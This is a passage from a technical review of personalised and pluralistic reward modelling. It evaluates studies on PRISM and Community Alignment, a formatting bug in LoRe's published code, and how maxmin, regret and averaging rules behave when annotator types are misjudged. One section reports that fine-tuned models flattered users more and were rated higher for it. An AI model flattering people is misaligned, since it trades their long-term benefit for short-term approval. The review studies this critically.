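Each reward is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding computed by Skywork, a base reward model. The researchers used 200 people from Community Alignment who had at least 50 English-language pairs each. The median was 225 pairs per person, since choosing the best of four responses can give three pairs. They also used 1,029 people from PRISM, who had about a tenth as much data each.

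On Community Alignment, Skywork's own reward predicted 64.0 percent of held-out choices, and the fitted model added 3.0 points. The personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points, so the whole gain came from the shared part. Removing the penalty on large deviations, which might have suppressed real tastes, made no difference. The deviations also didn't help among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

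Personal terms didn't help predict the choices of 60 people left out of the fitting either. The shared part alone predicted 66.6 percent of their choices. Adding a deviation fitted to five of a person's pairs lowered this to 65.4 percent, and fitting it to 50 pairs gave 66.1 percent.

On both datasets, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else. The researchers also split 941 Community Alignment annotators into random halves. The shared reward from one half predicted 67.0 percent of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2 percent for that half's own shared reward.

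However, the shared reward is partly specific to the dataset it was fitted to. The one fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8 percent of choices on Community Alignment, while Skywork predicted 63.6 percent on the same split. The shared reward may therefore reflect the dataset's prompts, responses and instructions as well as what people have in common.

### Whether the method could have found personal tastes

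A null result means little if the method can't detect personal tastes that exist, so the researchers tested it on 60 artificial users who were given different tastes. In 37 percent of the response pairs, each response was preferred by at least one user. On one split of the data, a single reward for everybody predicted 52 percent of choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91 percent.

They also planted preferences in PRISM, in effect creating two opposed latent types. They picked a direction in the embedding space, removed people's existing preferences along it, and inserted a new one that was positive for one group of users and negative for the other. With 15 comparisons per person, held-out accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent, so a typical participant's data are enough to reveal a split like this one.

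But the planted split was extreme. The inserted signal was half as long as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of that difference along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of its length (64 is the square root of 4,096), so the planted signal was about 32 times as large as the ordinary variation in that direction. The test makes a strong, simple split in PRISM unlikely but does not rule out milder ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition* similarly concludes that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist.

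### A bug in LoRe's published results

The same paper removes some of the earlier evidence for personal models. Bose and colleagues had reported much higher accuracies for LoRe, their low-rank method, but the paper shows that LoRe's public code stored the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected response as a Python list. Every rejected response therefore reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around it, and a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation.

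After the researchers formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 percent, roughly the base reward model's accuracy. The LoRe team confirmed privately that the formatting bug had affected their published accuracies. The researchers also fixed a second bug that had made the code use the wrong set of numbers as the base model's reward.

On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5 percent of the choices it had trained on but only 61 percent of new ones, 3.2 points below Skywork. It had largely memorised its training data. LoRe's published accuracies are no longer evidence that personal weights help, but this result doesn't refute the low-rank formula, which *Reward Basis Decomposition* also uses, with signed weights and a different penalty.

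### The PRISM-X experiment

Predicting choices is only a means to giving people better answers. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had the 530 returning PRISM participants, who came from 52 countries, compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The personalised model was Llama 3.1 8B trained with P-DPO, using everyone's PRISM ratings and ten learned vectors for each person.
- The pooled model was the same Llama model trained with ordinary DPO on the same ratings.
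- The base model was Llama without this extra training.
- The prompted model was an 8B or 70B Llama model that read a description of the participant, which contained either demographics alone or demographics plus a summary by GPT-4o of the person's earlier answers and conversations.

Participants did this in four subject areas, including emotional wellbeing, which wasn't in the original study. They wrote a prompt, picked the best of the four responses, talked to all the models for at least two minutes, and then ranked the conversations and rated them from 0 to 100.

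| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with base | Average length of first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | 262 characters |

The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personalised model's improvement in rating. The personalised model's remaining lead of 1.46 points was statistically reliable, but its lead in first choices was borderline, and the two models didn't differ reliably in how often participants ranked them first after the full conversations. Judging by the first choices, a person deciding between only these two would pick the personalised model about 53 percent of the time.

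Even this small lead may not come from personal tastes, because P-DPO changes the training procedure as well as adding information about the user. A fifth model that used another participant's vectors instead of the user's own would have shown how much of the lead depends on having the right person's data.

The experiment could also understate how much people differ. Kirk and colleagues point out that a pooled model can learn which answers suit which prompts. If people who ask about religion tend to want a certain kind of answer, the model can give it to them without any information about who they are. The pooled model may therefore have already been partly adapted to participants who returned to their old subjects.

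Prompting did badly here, but the models were small by current standards and the researchers hadn't optimised the prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best current assistants.

### Length, flattery and stated wishes

Some of the improvement over the base model came from longer answers. An extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the 49 extra characters in the fine-tuned models' responses would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The odds were actually 1.31 times the base model's for the pooled model and 1.46 times for the personalised one. Length could explain most of the pooled model's advantage and over half of the personalised model's. It can't explain the gap between the two models, because their first responses were about equally long.

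Length isn't always so important. On Community Alignment, picking the response with more words predicted only 50.8 percent of choices.

Fine-tuning also increased flattery (excessive agreement and praise) by 0.50 points and attempts to build a personal relationship by 0.63, on a 1-to-10 scale scored by a language model. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of either trait. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of flattery was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the half-point increase corresponds to about 1.1 rating points, nearly as much as the personalised model's lead over the pooled one. Specific, concrete answers had a stronger association with ratings, at 4.88 rating points per point on the scale.

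These are short-term judgments. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may rate flattery highly in a brief conversation but be worse off for it over months of use. A higher rating is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, for both pooled and personalised models.

Changing tastes probably don't explain the small gain from modelling individuals. When participants read the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their wishes. Nearly half edited it, but mostly in small ways. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42 to 50 percent of participants. However, people can keep a general wish such as "be factual" while changing their minds about particular answers, so stable descriptions don't guarantee stable choices.

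### Simulated users and real ones

Much of the earlier evidence for personal models comes from artificial users, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographics, stated wishes and description of their own values. In one version it held its own conversations with the four models, and in an easier version it only ranked the real participant's conversations.

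The simulated users were good at predicting averages. They ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants in the version with new conversations, but reversed the top two in the easier version, which matters for judging whether personalisation beats pooling.

The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. The simulated user's favourite model matched the real participant's 32 percent of the time with new conversations and 40 percent with the real ones, compared with 25 percent by chance. Participants weren't always consistent either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69 percent of the time.

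Simulated users also strongly favoured whichever model came first in their input. After holding their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 45 percent of the time and the last one 7 percent of the time, although the order was random. Real participants ranked the model in each position best between 23 and 29 percent of the time.

Real participants discussed abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, while simulated ones tended to choose safer subjects such as remote work and universal basic income. The simulated conversations also varied much less from user to user.

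A developer could reasonably use simulations like these to rank several models roughly, but they are a poor test of personalisation, which depends on knowing what a particular person would choose.

### Better results on contested comparisons

The most encouraging results come from a benchmark that leaves out comparisons on which people are unlikely to disagree. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built it from PRISM and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They first kept only people with at least five comparisons. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove questions on which reasonable people would not disagree, such as requests to sort a list of numbers. Finally, they removed comparisons on which five language models all gave the same verdict. For PRISM, the first step left 52,580 comparisons by 1,294 people,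 and the other two reduced these to 16,705 comparisons by 720 people.

A test on all the data measures how much a developer would gain overall by knowing who is asking, while a test on the filtered data measures the gain where taste has the most room to affect the choice. Suppose personal information adds 5 points of accuracy on the contested comparisons and nothing elsewhere. Contested comparisons make up about 32 percent of those left after the first step, so the gain across all the comparisons left after that step would be only 1.6 points. A null result on all the data is therefore compatible with a modest gain on the filtered data.

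The filter is an imperfect measure of human disagreement. PRISM's participants rarely judged the same responses, so Ryan and colleagues relied on disagreement between language models, which could also mean that two responses are nearly equal in quality. The filter also removes comparisons that all five models got right, which lowers the accuracy of similar models used as judges and makes a fine-tuned reward model look better by comparison.

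SynthesizeMe writes a prompt for each person. A language model suggests reasons for the person's past choices, and the method keeps the reasons that help predict their other choices. It uses these reasons to write a short description of the person, then adds a few of their most informative comparisons. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the best version raised accuracy on PRISM from 54.4 to 57.8 percent.

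A pooled reward model fine-tuned on the original data did much better. With an 8B model, Ryan and colleagues report 64.3 percent for the pooled model and 63.1 percent after adding the personal descriptions. With a 70B model, the figures were 63.5 and 64.0 percent. Each figure has a margin of about 1.7 points, so the descriptions made no clear difference.

The descriptions did contain some information about people. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56 percent of the 70B model's descriptions matched what the person had said they wanted from an AI, and that 46 to 47 percent matched what a randomly chosen person had said. This information was apparently too weak to improve on what the pooled model had already learned.

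Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, obtained the best results on this benchmark. Their reward model reads three of a person's past choices, writes a description of the person and a list of weighted criteria, and then scores the responses. It can give the same person different criteria for different subjects. They also reran the other methods, with these accuracies on PRISM:

| Method | 8B model | 70B model |
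|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge without user information | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe | 54.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuned pooled reward model | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 66.2% |

P-GenRM beats the pooled model by 2.0 points at the smaller size and 2.8 at the larger. Standard errors are mostly between 0.5 and 0.8 points, so the lead is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because P-GenRM reasons in writing before it gives a score, while the pooled model outputs a number directly. Training the same reasoning model without any user information would isolate the value of knowing the user.

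The nearest thing to that test used OpenAI's o3 as a judge, without further training, on a sample of PRISM. Accuracy was 62.4 percent with no information about the user and 64.0 percent when o3 first wrote a description of the person. It rose to 66.2 percent when o3 also had the person's stated wishes and their ratings of which qualities matter. The paper gives no margins of error, but the figures suggest that information about people helps on contested comparisons, and that much of the help comes from what people say they want, which a latent type inferred from choices alone would not include.

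### What the user prototypes add

P-GenRM also offers a test of types. It groups its descriptions of users around 50 prototypes and can add scores based on the preferences of similar users with the same prototype. With 16 scores based on the person's own data and eight based on similar users, the 8B model's accuracy on PRISM rose to 68.1 percent.

Most of this rise comes from averaging more scores. With 32 scores based on the person's own data and none from similar users, accuracy was already 67.7 percent. A fairer comparison keeps the total number of scores fixed:

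| Total scores | All from the person's own data | Half from similar users |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.8% | 66.2% |
| 16 | 66.7% | 67.4% |
| 32 | 67.7% | 64.6% |

Similar users might help a little when there are few scores, but those differences are within the margins of error. With 32 scores, adding similar users clearly hurts. Eight similar users alone gave only 57.7 percent. If people with the same prototype shared one reward function, as members of a latent type do by definition, their preferences should have been a much better substitute for the person's own.

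Fifty prototypes for 720 people also don't look like a few distinct types. Borrowing from similar users can help even without distinct types, because people close together on a continuum have similar tastes.

One result does favour modelling differences. The P-GenRM paper also averages accuracy over the prototypes, so that small prototypes count as much as large ones. P-GenRM scored 65.2 percent on this measure, almost the same as its overall accuracy. The pooled 70B model scored 60.6 percent, compared with 63.4 percent overall, which suggests that it predicts less common preferences less well. Supporters of maxmin worry about this pattern, but the groups come from P-GenRM's own descriptions, and a different grouping might show a smaller gap.

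### When the relevant preference is known

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) creates contested comparisons because they are difficult to find. It starts from questions that people asked online, each with a list of points the person wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these points and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated both highly for accuracy, but rated the responses that avoided the points somewhat lower on general quality.

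Without any information about the user, the best reward model reached 75.9 percent accuracy in its best subject area. With the correct list of points, Gemini 3 Flash reached 98 to 99 percent in all three subject areas. Knowing what a person wants can therefore raise accuracy by more than 20 percentage points when two responses differ only in that respect.

Inferring what the person wants was much harder. When Ma and colleagues gave fine-tuned reward models information drawn from the user's history, accuracy improved in 12 of 15 tests with an 8B model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3B model. The benchmark has one question per user, and its labels are based on the lists rather than on choices between responses. The results show that personal information can be useful, but they provide no evidence about lasting tastes or types and don't bear directly on PRISM.

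### Whether the responses were too alike

The main reply to the null results is that the responses people compared were too similar to reveal much disagreement. Suppose someone puts a weight of 4 on traditional values. If two responses differ by 1 in how traditional they are, this person picks the more traditional one 98 percent of the time. If they differ by only 0.1, the person picks it 60 percent of the time, and a model would need far more comparisons to detect the preference. PRISM reduced the variation further by telling its models to keep responses under 50 words, so people had little chance to show that they like long answers.

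Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, give good evidence that this happens. They used three sets of candidate responses to PRISM's prompts. In the first, one model generated each response independently. The second was PRISM's original set from 21 models. In the third, one model wrote deliberately varied responses together, as in Community Alignment. A GPT-4o judge then labelled every comparison according to a single value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on the labels.

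With either of the first two sets, the trained models expressed the chosen value barely more than before. With the varied responses, fine-tuned models beat the original model in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The judge applied the same standard throughout, so human inconsistency can't explain the failures. The experiment shows that even a consistent preference can be nearly undetectable when the responses are too similar. It doesn't show how strongly real PRISM participants disagree, because it didn't use their choices.

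Community Alignment was designed to fix this. For opening prompts, annotators usually chose among three responses varied in this way and one default response. If similar responses were the only reason for the null result on PRISM, personal terms should have helped on Community Alignment, where each person also supplied about ten times as much data. *Reward Basis Decomposition* found that they added nothing. This weakens the reply considerably but doesn't refute it, for several reasons.

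The method may have been unable to represent the relevant tastes. It computes each reward as a weighted sum of Skywork's fixed embeddings. Skywork was trained to predict preferences across many annotators, so it may have discarded features that people disagree about. The planted preferences can't rule this out, because the researchers defined them as directions in those same embeddings. A weighted sum also can't represent a taste that depends on the situation, such as wanting brief answers about recipes and thorough ones about medicine, unless the embeddings already combine subject and length.

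The sample also included only comparisons in English. This left out two thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons and most of the evidence about people in France, Italy and Brazil, so the result could miss large differences between countries.

An average over 200 people can easily miss a rare type. A type that makes up 1 percent of the population would have about two members in the sample. If personal terms raised accuracy for those two by 10 points and did nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.1 points, less than the reported spread of 0.19. So the null result is better evidence against personalising for the typical annotator than against the existence of a small group that the pooled model serves badly.

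## How each rule behaves when the types are wrong

A developer can misjudge how much a type cares, how many types there are, or who belongs to which. The four approaches react very differently to these mistakes. Suppose 80 percent of annotators belong to type 1, the majority, and 20 percent to type 2, the minority, and ignore the penalty for drift:

| Response | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Weighted average |
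|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 1.4 |

Maximising the average reward picks A. Pooling also picks A, because A wins 73 percent of its comparisons with B and 55 percent of those with C. Maxmin chooses C 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, so both types get an expected reward of 1.2. Personalisation gives the majority A and the minority B, so everyone gets a reward of 2.

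### A minority that barely cares

If the minority's rewards are divided by ten, to 0, 0.2 and 0.1, pooling and the average still choose A, and personalisation still gives everyone their favourite. But maxmin gives B 87.5 percent of the time and C the rest, and both types get about 0.19. Compared with giving everyone C, the minority gains less than 0.09 and the majority loses 1.3. Because the minority can never get more than 0.2, maxmin counts them as the worse-off group under almost any policy, so their preferences largely determine the result even though they have little at stake.

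A developer could instead minimise the largest regret across types. A type's regret, or alignment gap, is how far its reward falls short of what its own best policy would give it. The minority's regret can't exceed 0.2 here, so this rule gives A two-thirds of the time and C one-third, leaving each type with a regret of 0.17. In the original example, both types could get 2, and the two rules choose the same policy.

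### Zero points and the size of rewards

The minority's rewards are close to zero only because the example gives each type's least favourite response a reward of zero. Other zero points fit the comparisons equally well:

| Response or value set to zero for each type | Maxmin policy |
|---|---|
| Least favourite response | B 87.5%, C 12.5% |
| Average of the three responses | C 79%, B 21% |
| Favourite response | A 67%, C 33% |

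All three rows describe the same annotators and predict the same choices. The last row is the same as minimising the largest regret.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the constant it adds to every reward may change which policy is best. *MPO* (Wang and colleagues) points out that if one reward function is lower than the others for every response, it largely determines the maxmin policy. More comparisons wouldn't provide a zero point for the rewards, so the developer must supply one, if only by assuming it in the reward model.

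The size of a type's rewards is less arbitrary, because Bradley-Terry fitting estimates it from how consistently people choose. Someone who values B at 2 more than A chooses B 88 percent of the time, while someone who values it at 0.2 more chooses it 55 percent of the time. But carelessness also makes choices less consistent. If the minority had its original rewards but clicked at random on half its comparisons, it would choose B over A 69 percent of the time, and the fitted difference would be 0.8 instead of 2. With random clicks on seven comparisons in eight, the fitted difference would be 0.19, about the same as for a careful minority that barely prefers B.

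The regret rule then goes wrong. If the minority cares a great deal but answers carelessly, the policy that gives A two-thirds of the time leaves the minority with a true reward of 0.33 out of a possible 2.

### What regret and rescaling cost

Chidambaram and colleagues fit annotator types, then minimise the largest regret across them, calculating regret from the policies trained for each type. On simulated survey answers, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. On simulated choices between personality descriptions, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for DPO. In the second test, they built three types into the data but reported regret for four, so we can't tell from the result how much regret the original three types had.

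Calculating regret requires estimating the best reward each type could get. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) proves, for prediction losses, that errors in such estimates matter only if they differ between groups. Overestimating both types' best rewards by 0.3 would change nothing. In the case where the minority barely cares, overestimating only the minority's best reward by 0.3 would raise C from 33 to 83 percent. Uneven errors are likely because small types supply the least data.

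Regret can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with three prediction models. The first has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, the second 0.5 and 0.9, and the third slightly over 0.5 and 0.4. Minimising the largest regret picks the second, although the third looks more sensible, because the first model sets group 1's benchmark at zero despite being useless for group 2. If the first model were removed, the same rule would pick the third.

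Regret is more useful against noise. Ramesh and colleagues minimise the largest prediction loss of any group, and a group that clicks at random is always hard to predict. Suppose one reward model has to serve two groups, one that clicks at random and one that chooses A over B 90 percent of the time. The largest loss is smallest when the model learns no preference, because any preference makes the random clicks harder to predict. Minimising the largest regret instead gives A a reward 0.92 higher than B's, because no model could predict the random clicks better than a coin toss. Ramesh and colleagues reduce the problem by telling the policy which group each person belongs to. In Agarwal and Zhang's example of unequal noise, minimising the largest loss leaves a largest regret of 0.21 when 0.03 was achievable.

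A developer can also rescale each type's rewards to run from 0 to 1. This restores the minority's rewards to their full range, and maxmin returns to 80 percent C and 20 percent B. But it also gives random clickers, whose fitted rewards differ only by chance, as much influence as people with strong preferences.

Maximising the product of the types' rewards avoids the scale problem, as *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) illustrates with a small game. In our example, C has the highest product whether or not we divide the minority's rewards by ten. The zero point still matters, because adding 5 to all the minority's rewards switches the choice to A. Park and colleagues mention Nash's bargaining solution, a version that first subtracts each party's lowest reward. This removes the effect of adding 5, but the choice can then depend on another irrelevant option. If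 we add a response D that the majority values at 0 and the minority at −5, the choice again switches to A, although the policy never uses D.

### Splitting one type into several

Suppose the algorithm splits the majority into two identical types, each with 40 percent of the annotators. The average doesn't change, because the two shares add up to the majority's original share. Maxmin doesn't change either, because repeating a score leaves the lowest score the same. Regret and personalisation are also unaffected, and pooling never uses the types.

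Splitting a type into identical copies does change the result under rules that give every type equal weight. With the original two types, C beats A by 1.25 to 1 on an equally weighted average. If we split the majority into three identical types, A beats C by 1.5 to 1.375. Zhong and colleagues weight their parties equally and acknowledge that this is a normative choice. Pooling has a related weakness. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes a case in which near-duplicate responses cause problems for standard RLHF.

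In practice the copies won't be identical, because each is fitted to less data. If we split a type into eight equal parts, the random error in each part's estimated reward is about 2.8 times as large as before. These errors mostly cancel in an average, but maxmin uses the lowest of the eight estimates, which will typically be too low by about four times the undivided type's standard error. Which part appears worst off is therefore largely a matter of chance. Brodkey and colleagues prove guarantees for many groups at once. The amount of data required grows only slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. If that group is 1 percent of the population, the total data required is therefore about 20 times what it would be at 20 percent.

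Splitting off outliers is more dangerous. Suppose one in 20 members of the minority, or 1 percent of all annotators, values A, B and C at 0, 1 and 0. Grouped with the minority, they have little effect, and maxmin chooses B 22 percent of the time. If the algorithm makes them a third type, maxmin chooses B 67 percent of the time and A the rest, and the majority's reward falls from 1.17 to 0.67. Maximising the average picks A in both cases. At the extreme, every person could be their own type, and *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that one person with zero welfare then forces both the minimum and the product to zero, whatever everyone else's welfare is.

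Minimising the largest regret gives 80 percent C and 20 percent B both before and after this split, because the outliers can lose only a little reward. It is more vulnerable than maxmin to outliers with large rewards. If the third type valued B at 4 instead of 1, minimising the largest regret would give B 67 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for maxmin. A small group can easily get such a large fitted reward by accident. If its members happen to choose B in every comparison, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the reward difference between B and the alternatives is infinite.

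### Putting people in the wrong type

Suppose the algorithm assigns some members of the majority to the minority type, and each type's fitted reward is the average of its members' rewards. Real models average choices rather than rewards, so the figures are approximate. Pooling and the average still pick A, because each person counts once.

Maxmin keeps its mix of C and B until 40 percent of the people in the "minority" type really belong to the majority. Beyond that it always gives C, which lowers the true minority's reward from 1.2 to 1, and beyond 67 percent it always gives A, which lowers it to 0. Maxmin therefore protects a minority only if its type is reasonably pure. Since the majority is four times as large, putting one in six of its members in the minority type is enough to reach 40 percent.

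If each type has its own policy, people placed in the wrong type get their least favourite response and a reward of zero. The average reward is then twice the share of people placed correctly, so the developer must place more than 80 percent correctly to do better than giving everyone A. It is safer to use each person's probability of belonging to the majority, in which case anyone between 40 and 67 percent should get C.

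The published tests suggest that imperfect types can still be useful. In the simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues, the clusters matched the planted groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). Separate reward models still raised accuracy in all three groups, by 7 to 33 points. But the held-out quarter had only 15 simulated annotators.

A more direct test randomises the labels. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) assigns each user to a cluster and scores a response by how far its reward is above or below that cluster's past average, divided by the cluster's usual spread. This raised accuracy from 63.8 to 65.8 percent on a task that involved predicting which of four films a person would watch next. Replacing some of the cluster labels with random ones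 reduced the gains, and replacing all of them eliminated the gains. The labels in this method only set the baseline for scoring responses, so wrong labels could do more harm in a method that uses them to decide which policy a person gets. Tests of maxmin with deliberately wrong types are hard to find.

### Cutting a continuum into groups

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum but defend types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret. How well the approximation works depends on the rule.

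Suppose each person has a position t between 0, the majority's taste, and 1, the minority's taste, and values each response at (1 − t) times the majority's reward plus t times the minority's. Most people are near 0, with the density at t proportional to (1 − t)³, so the average position is 0.2. The average reward of each response is then the same as in the original table. About 20 percent of people like C or B best, including under 3 percent who like B best.

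An analyst who cuts this population into equal-sized groups, ordered by position, would get these maxmin policies:

| Number of groups | Average position of the most extreme group | Maxmin policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.327 | A |
| 3 | 0.39 | C |
| 10 | 0.55 | C |
| 20 | 0.62 | C 80%, B 20% |

Under maxmin, the policy changes with the number of groups even though the annotators stay the same. Dividing them into more groups makes the worst-off group more extreme, and there is no correct number of groups. Averaging picks A however many groups there are, and pooling doesn't divide the annotators at all.

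Separate policies have the opposite problem, because they fail people at the edge when there are too few groups. With two groups, the average member of each prefers A, so everyone gets A, including the 20 percent who prefer something else. A personalised model could serve these people if it had enough data to estimate their positions.

### Limiting the influence of small groups

One fix is to set a minimum size for types. If a developer merges any type below 5 percent into its nearest neighbour, the 1 percent of outliers return to the minority and B falls back to 22 percent. But a real minority of 4 percent would also lose its protection.

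A smoother version maximises the average reward of the worst-off share of people, such as the worst-off 20 percent. The outliers make up at most a twentieth of that share, so the policy stays at 80 percent C and 20 percent B even after the algorithm splits them off. If every group makes up at least the chosen share of the population, even the worst-off group's average reward is at least as high as the average that the rule maximises. *Contextures* (2025) gives a result of this kind for prediction losses. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, but does need a good guess at the smallest group's size. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that finding one meant searching twice as many settings as its own method required.

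Another version averages over the k worst-off groups. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) recommends this when a few outlier groups would otherwise dominate. Unlike with maxmin, though, the result can change if the worst-off group is split into two identical groups, because they then fill two of the k places.

Averaging over the worst cases can still give outliers too much weight. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that training on the worst cases gave poor, unstable results on large prediction tasks, partly because of outliers. Its method ignores the very worst cases and concentrates on the next worst, which improved performance and stability. In preference data, the ignored cases could come from careless annotators or from a small group with unusual tastes, and the method doesn't distinguish between them.

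*Leximin* compares policies by their worst-off type and, if they tie, by the next worst-off, and so on. It improves on maxmin when a type is completely indifferent. If we add a type of random clickers with a reward of zero for every response, the lowest reward is zero under every policy and maxmin can't choose between them. Leximin moves on to the other types and picks the usual mix of C and B. But fitted rewards are never exactly equal across responses. If noise gives the random clickers a reward of 0.01 for B, the tie disappears and both rules pick a policy that gives B 99.5 percent of the time.

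Maximising a weighted average of the mean and the minimum is more robust to near-indifference than maxmin alone, though the developer must still choose the weight. In the example of the minority that barely cares, putting 10 percent of the weight on the mean and 90 percent on the minimum is enough to replace the policy that mostly gives B with one that always gives C. The same weights don't change the policy in the original example, and they don't help with the 1 percent of outliers, where B stays at 67 percent. Ramesh and colleagues explore such a compromise in an appendix, and Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, study a family of objectives that has maxmin as its limit.

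### Ignoring a real minority or indulging a false one

Maxmin looks fragile in these examples. A supporter could accept that it sometimes favours a false type but argue that ignoring a real minority is worse. Chakraborty and colleagues designed maxmin to prevent the latter.

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether the minority is real. If it isn't, its members share the majority's taste and answered carelessly. The worst-off type's reward would then be:

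| Policy | If the minority is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 |
| C 80%, B 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A developer who wants to maximise the worst-off type's expected reward should choose A if the chance that the minority is real is below one third, C if it is between one third and 60 percent, and the maxmin mix if it is higher. A developer who cares only about the average should choose A even if the minority is certainly real. So the defence works only if the developer gives priority to the worst-off or believes that the minority has more at stake than the table shows.

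Higher stakes make a large difference. If a real minority valued A at −10, because it found the response degrading or dangerous, C would be better for the worst-off type once the chance of a real minority passed about 4 percent, and better on average once it passed 22 percent. Comparisons measure such stakes poorly because the logistic function flattens out, so the developer would have to ask annotators how serious the harm is, or consult people who know the subject.

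The defence is also weaker when the algorithm fits many types. If each of ten types has an independent 10 percent chance of being an artefact, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is. If each type's least favourite response has a reward of zero, a type made up of careless annotators will have low rewards for every response, so maxmin is likely to prioritise that type.

A false type does less damage if each type has its own policy. If the "minority" were really careless members of the majority, each of them would lose 2 by being given B and the other 80 percent would be unaffected, an average loss of 0.4. Under the maxmin mix, everyone would lose 0.8.
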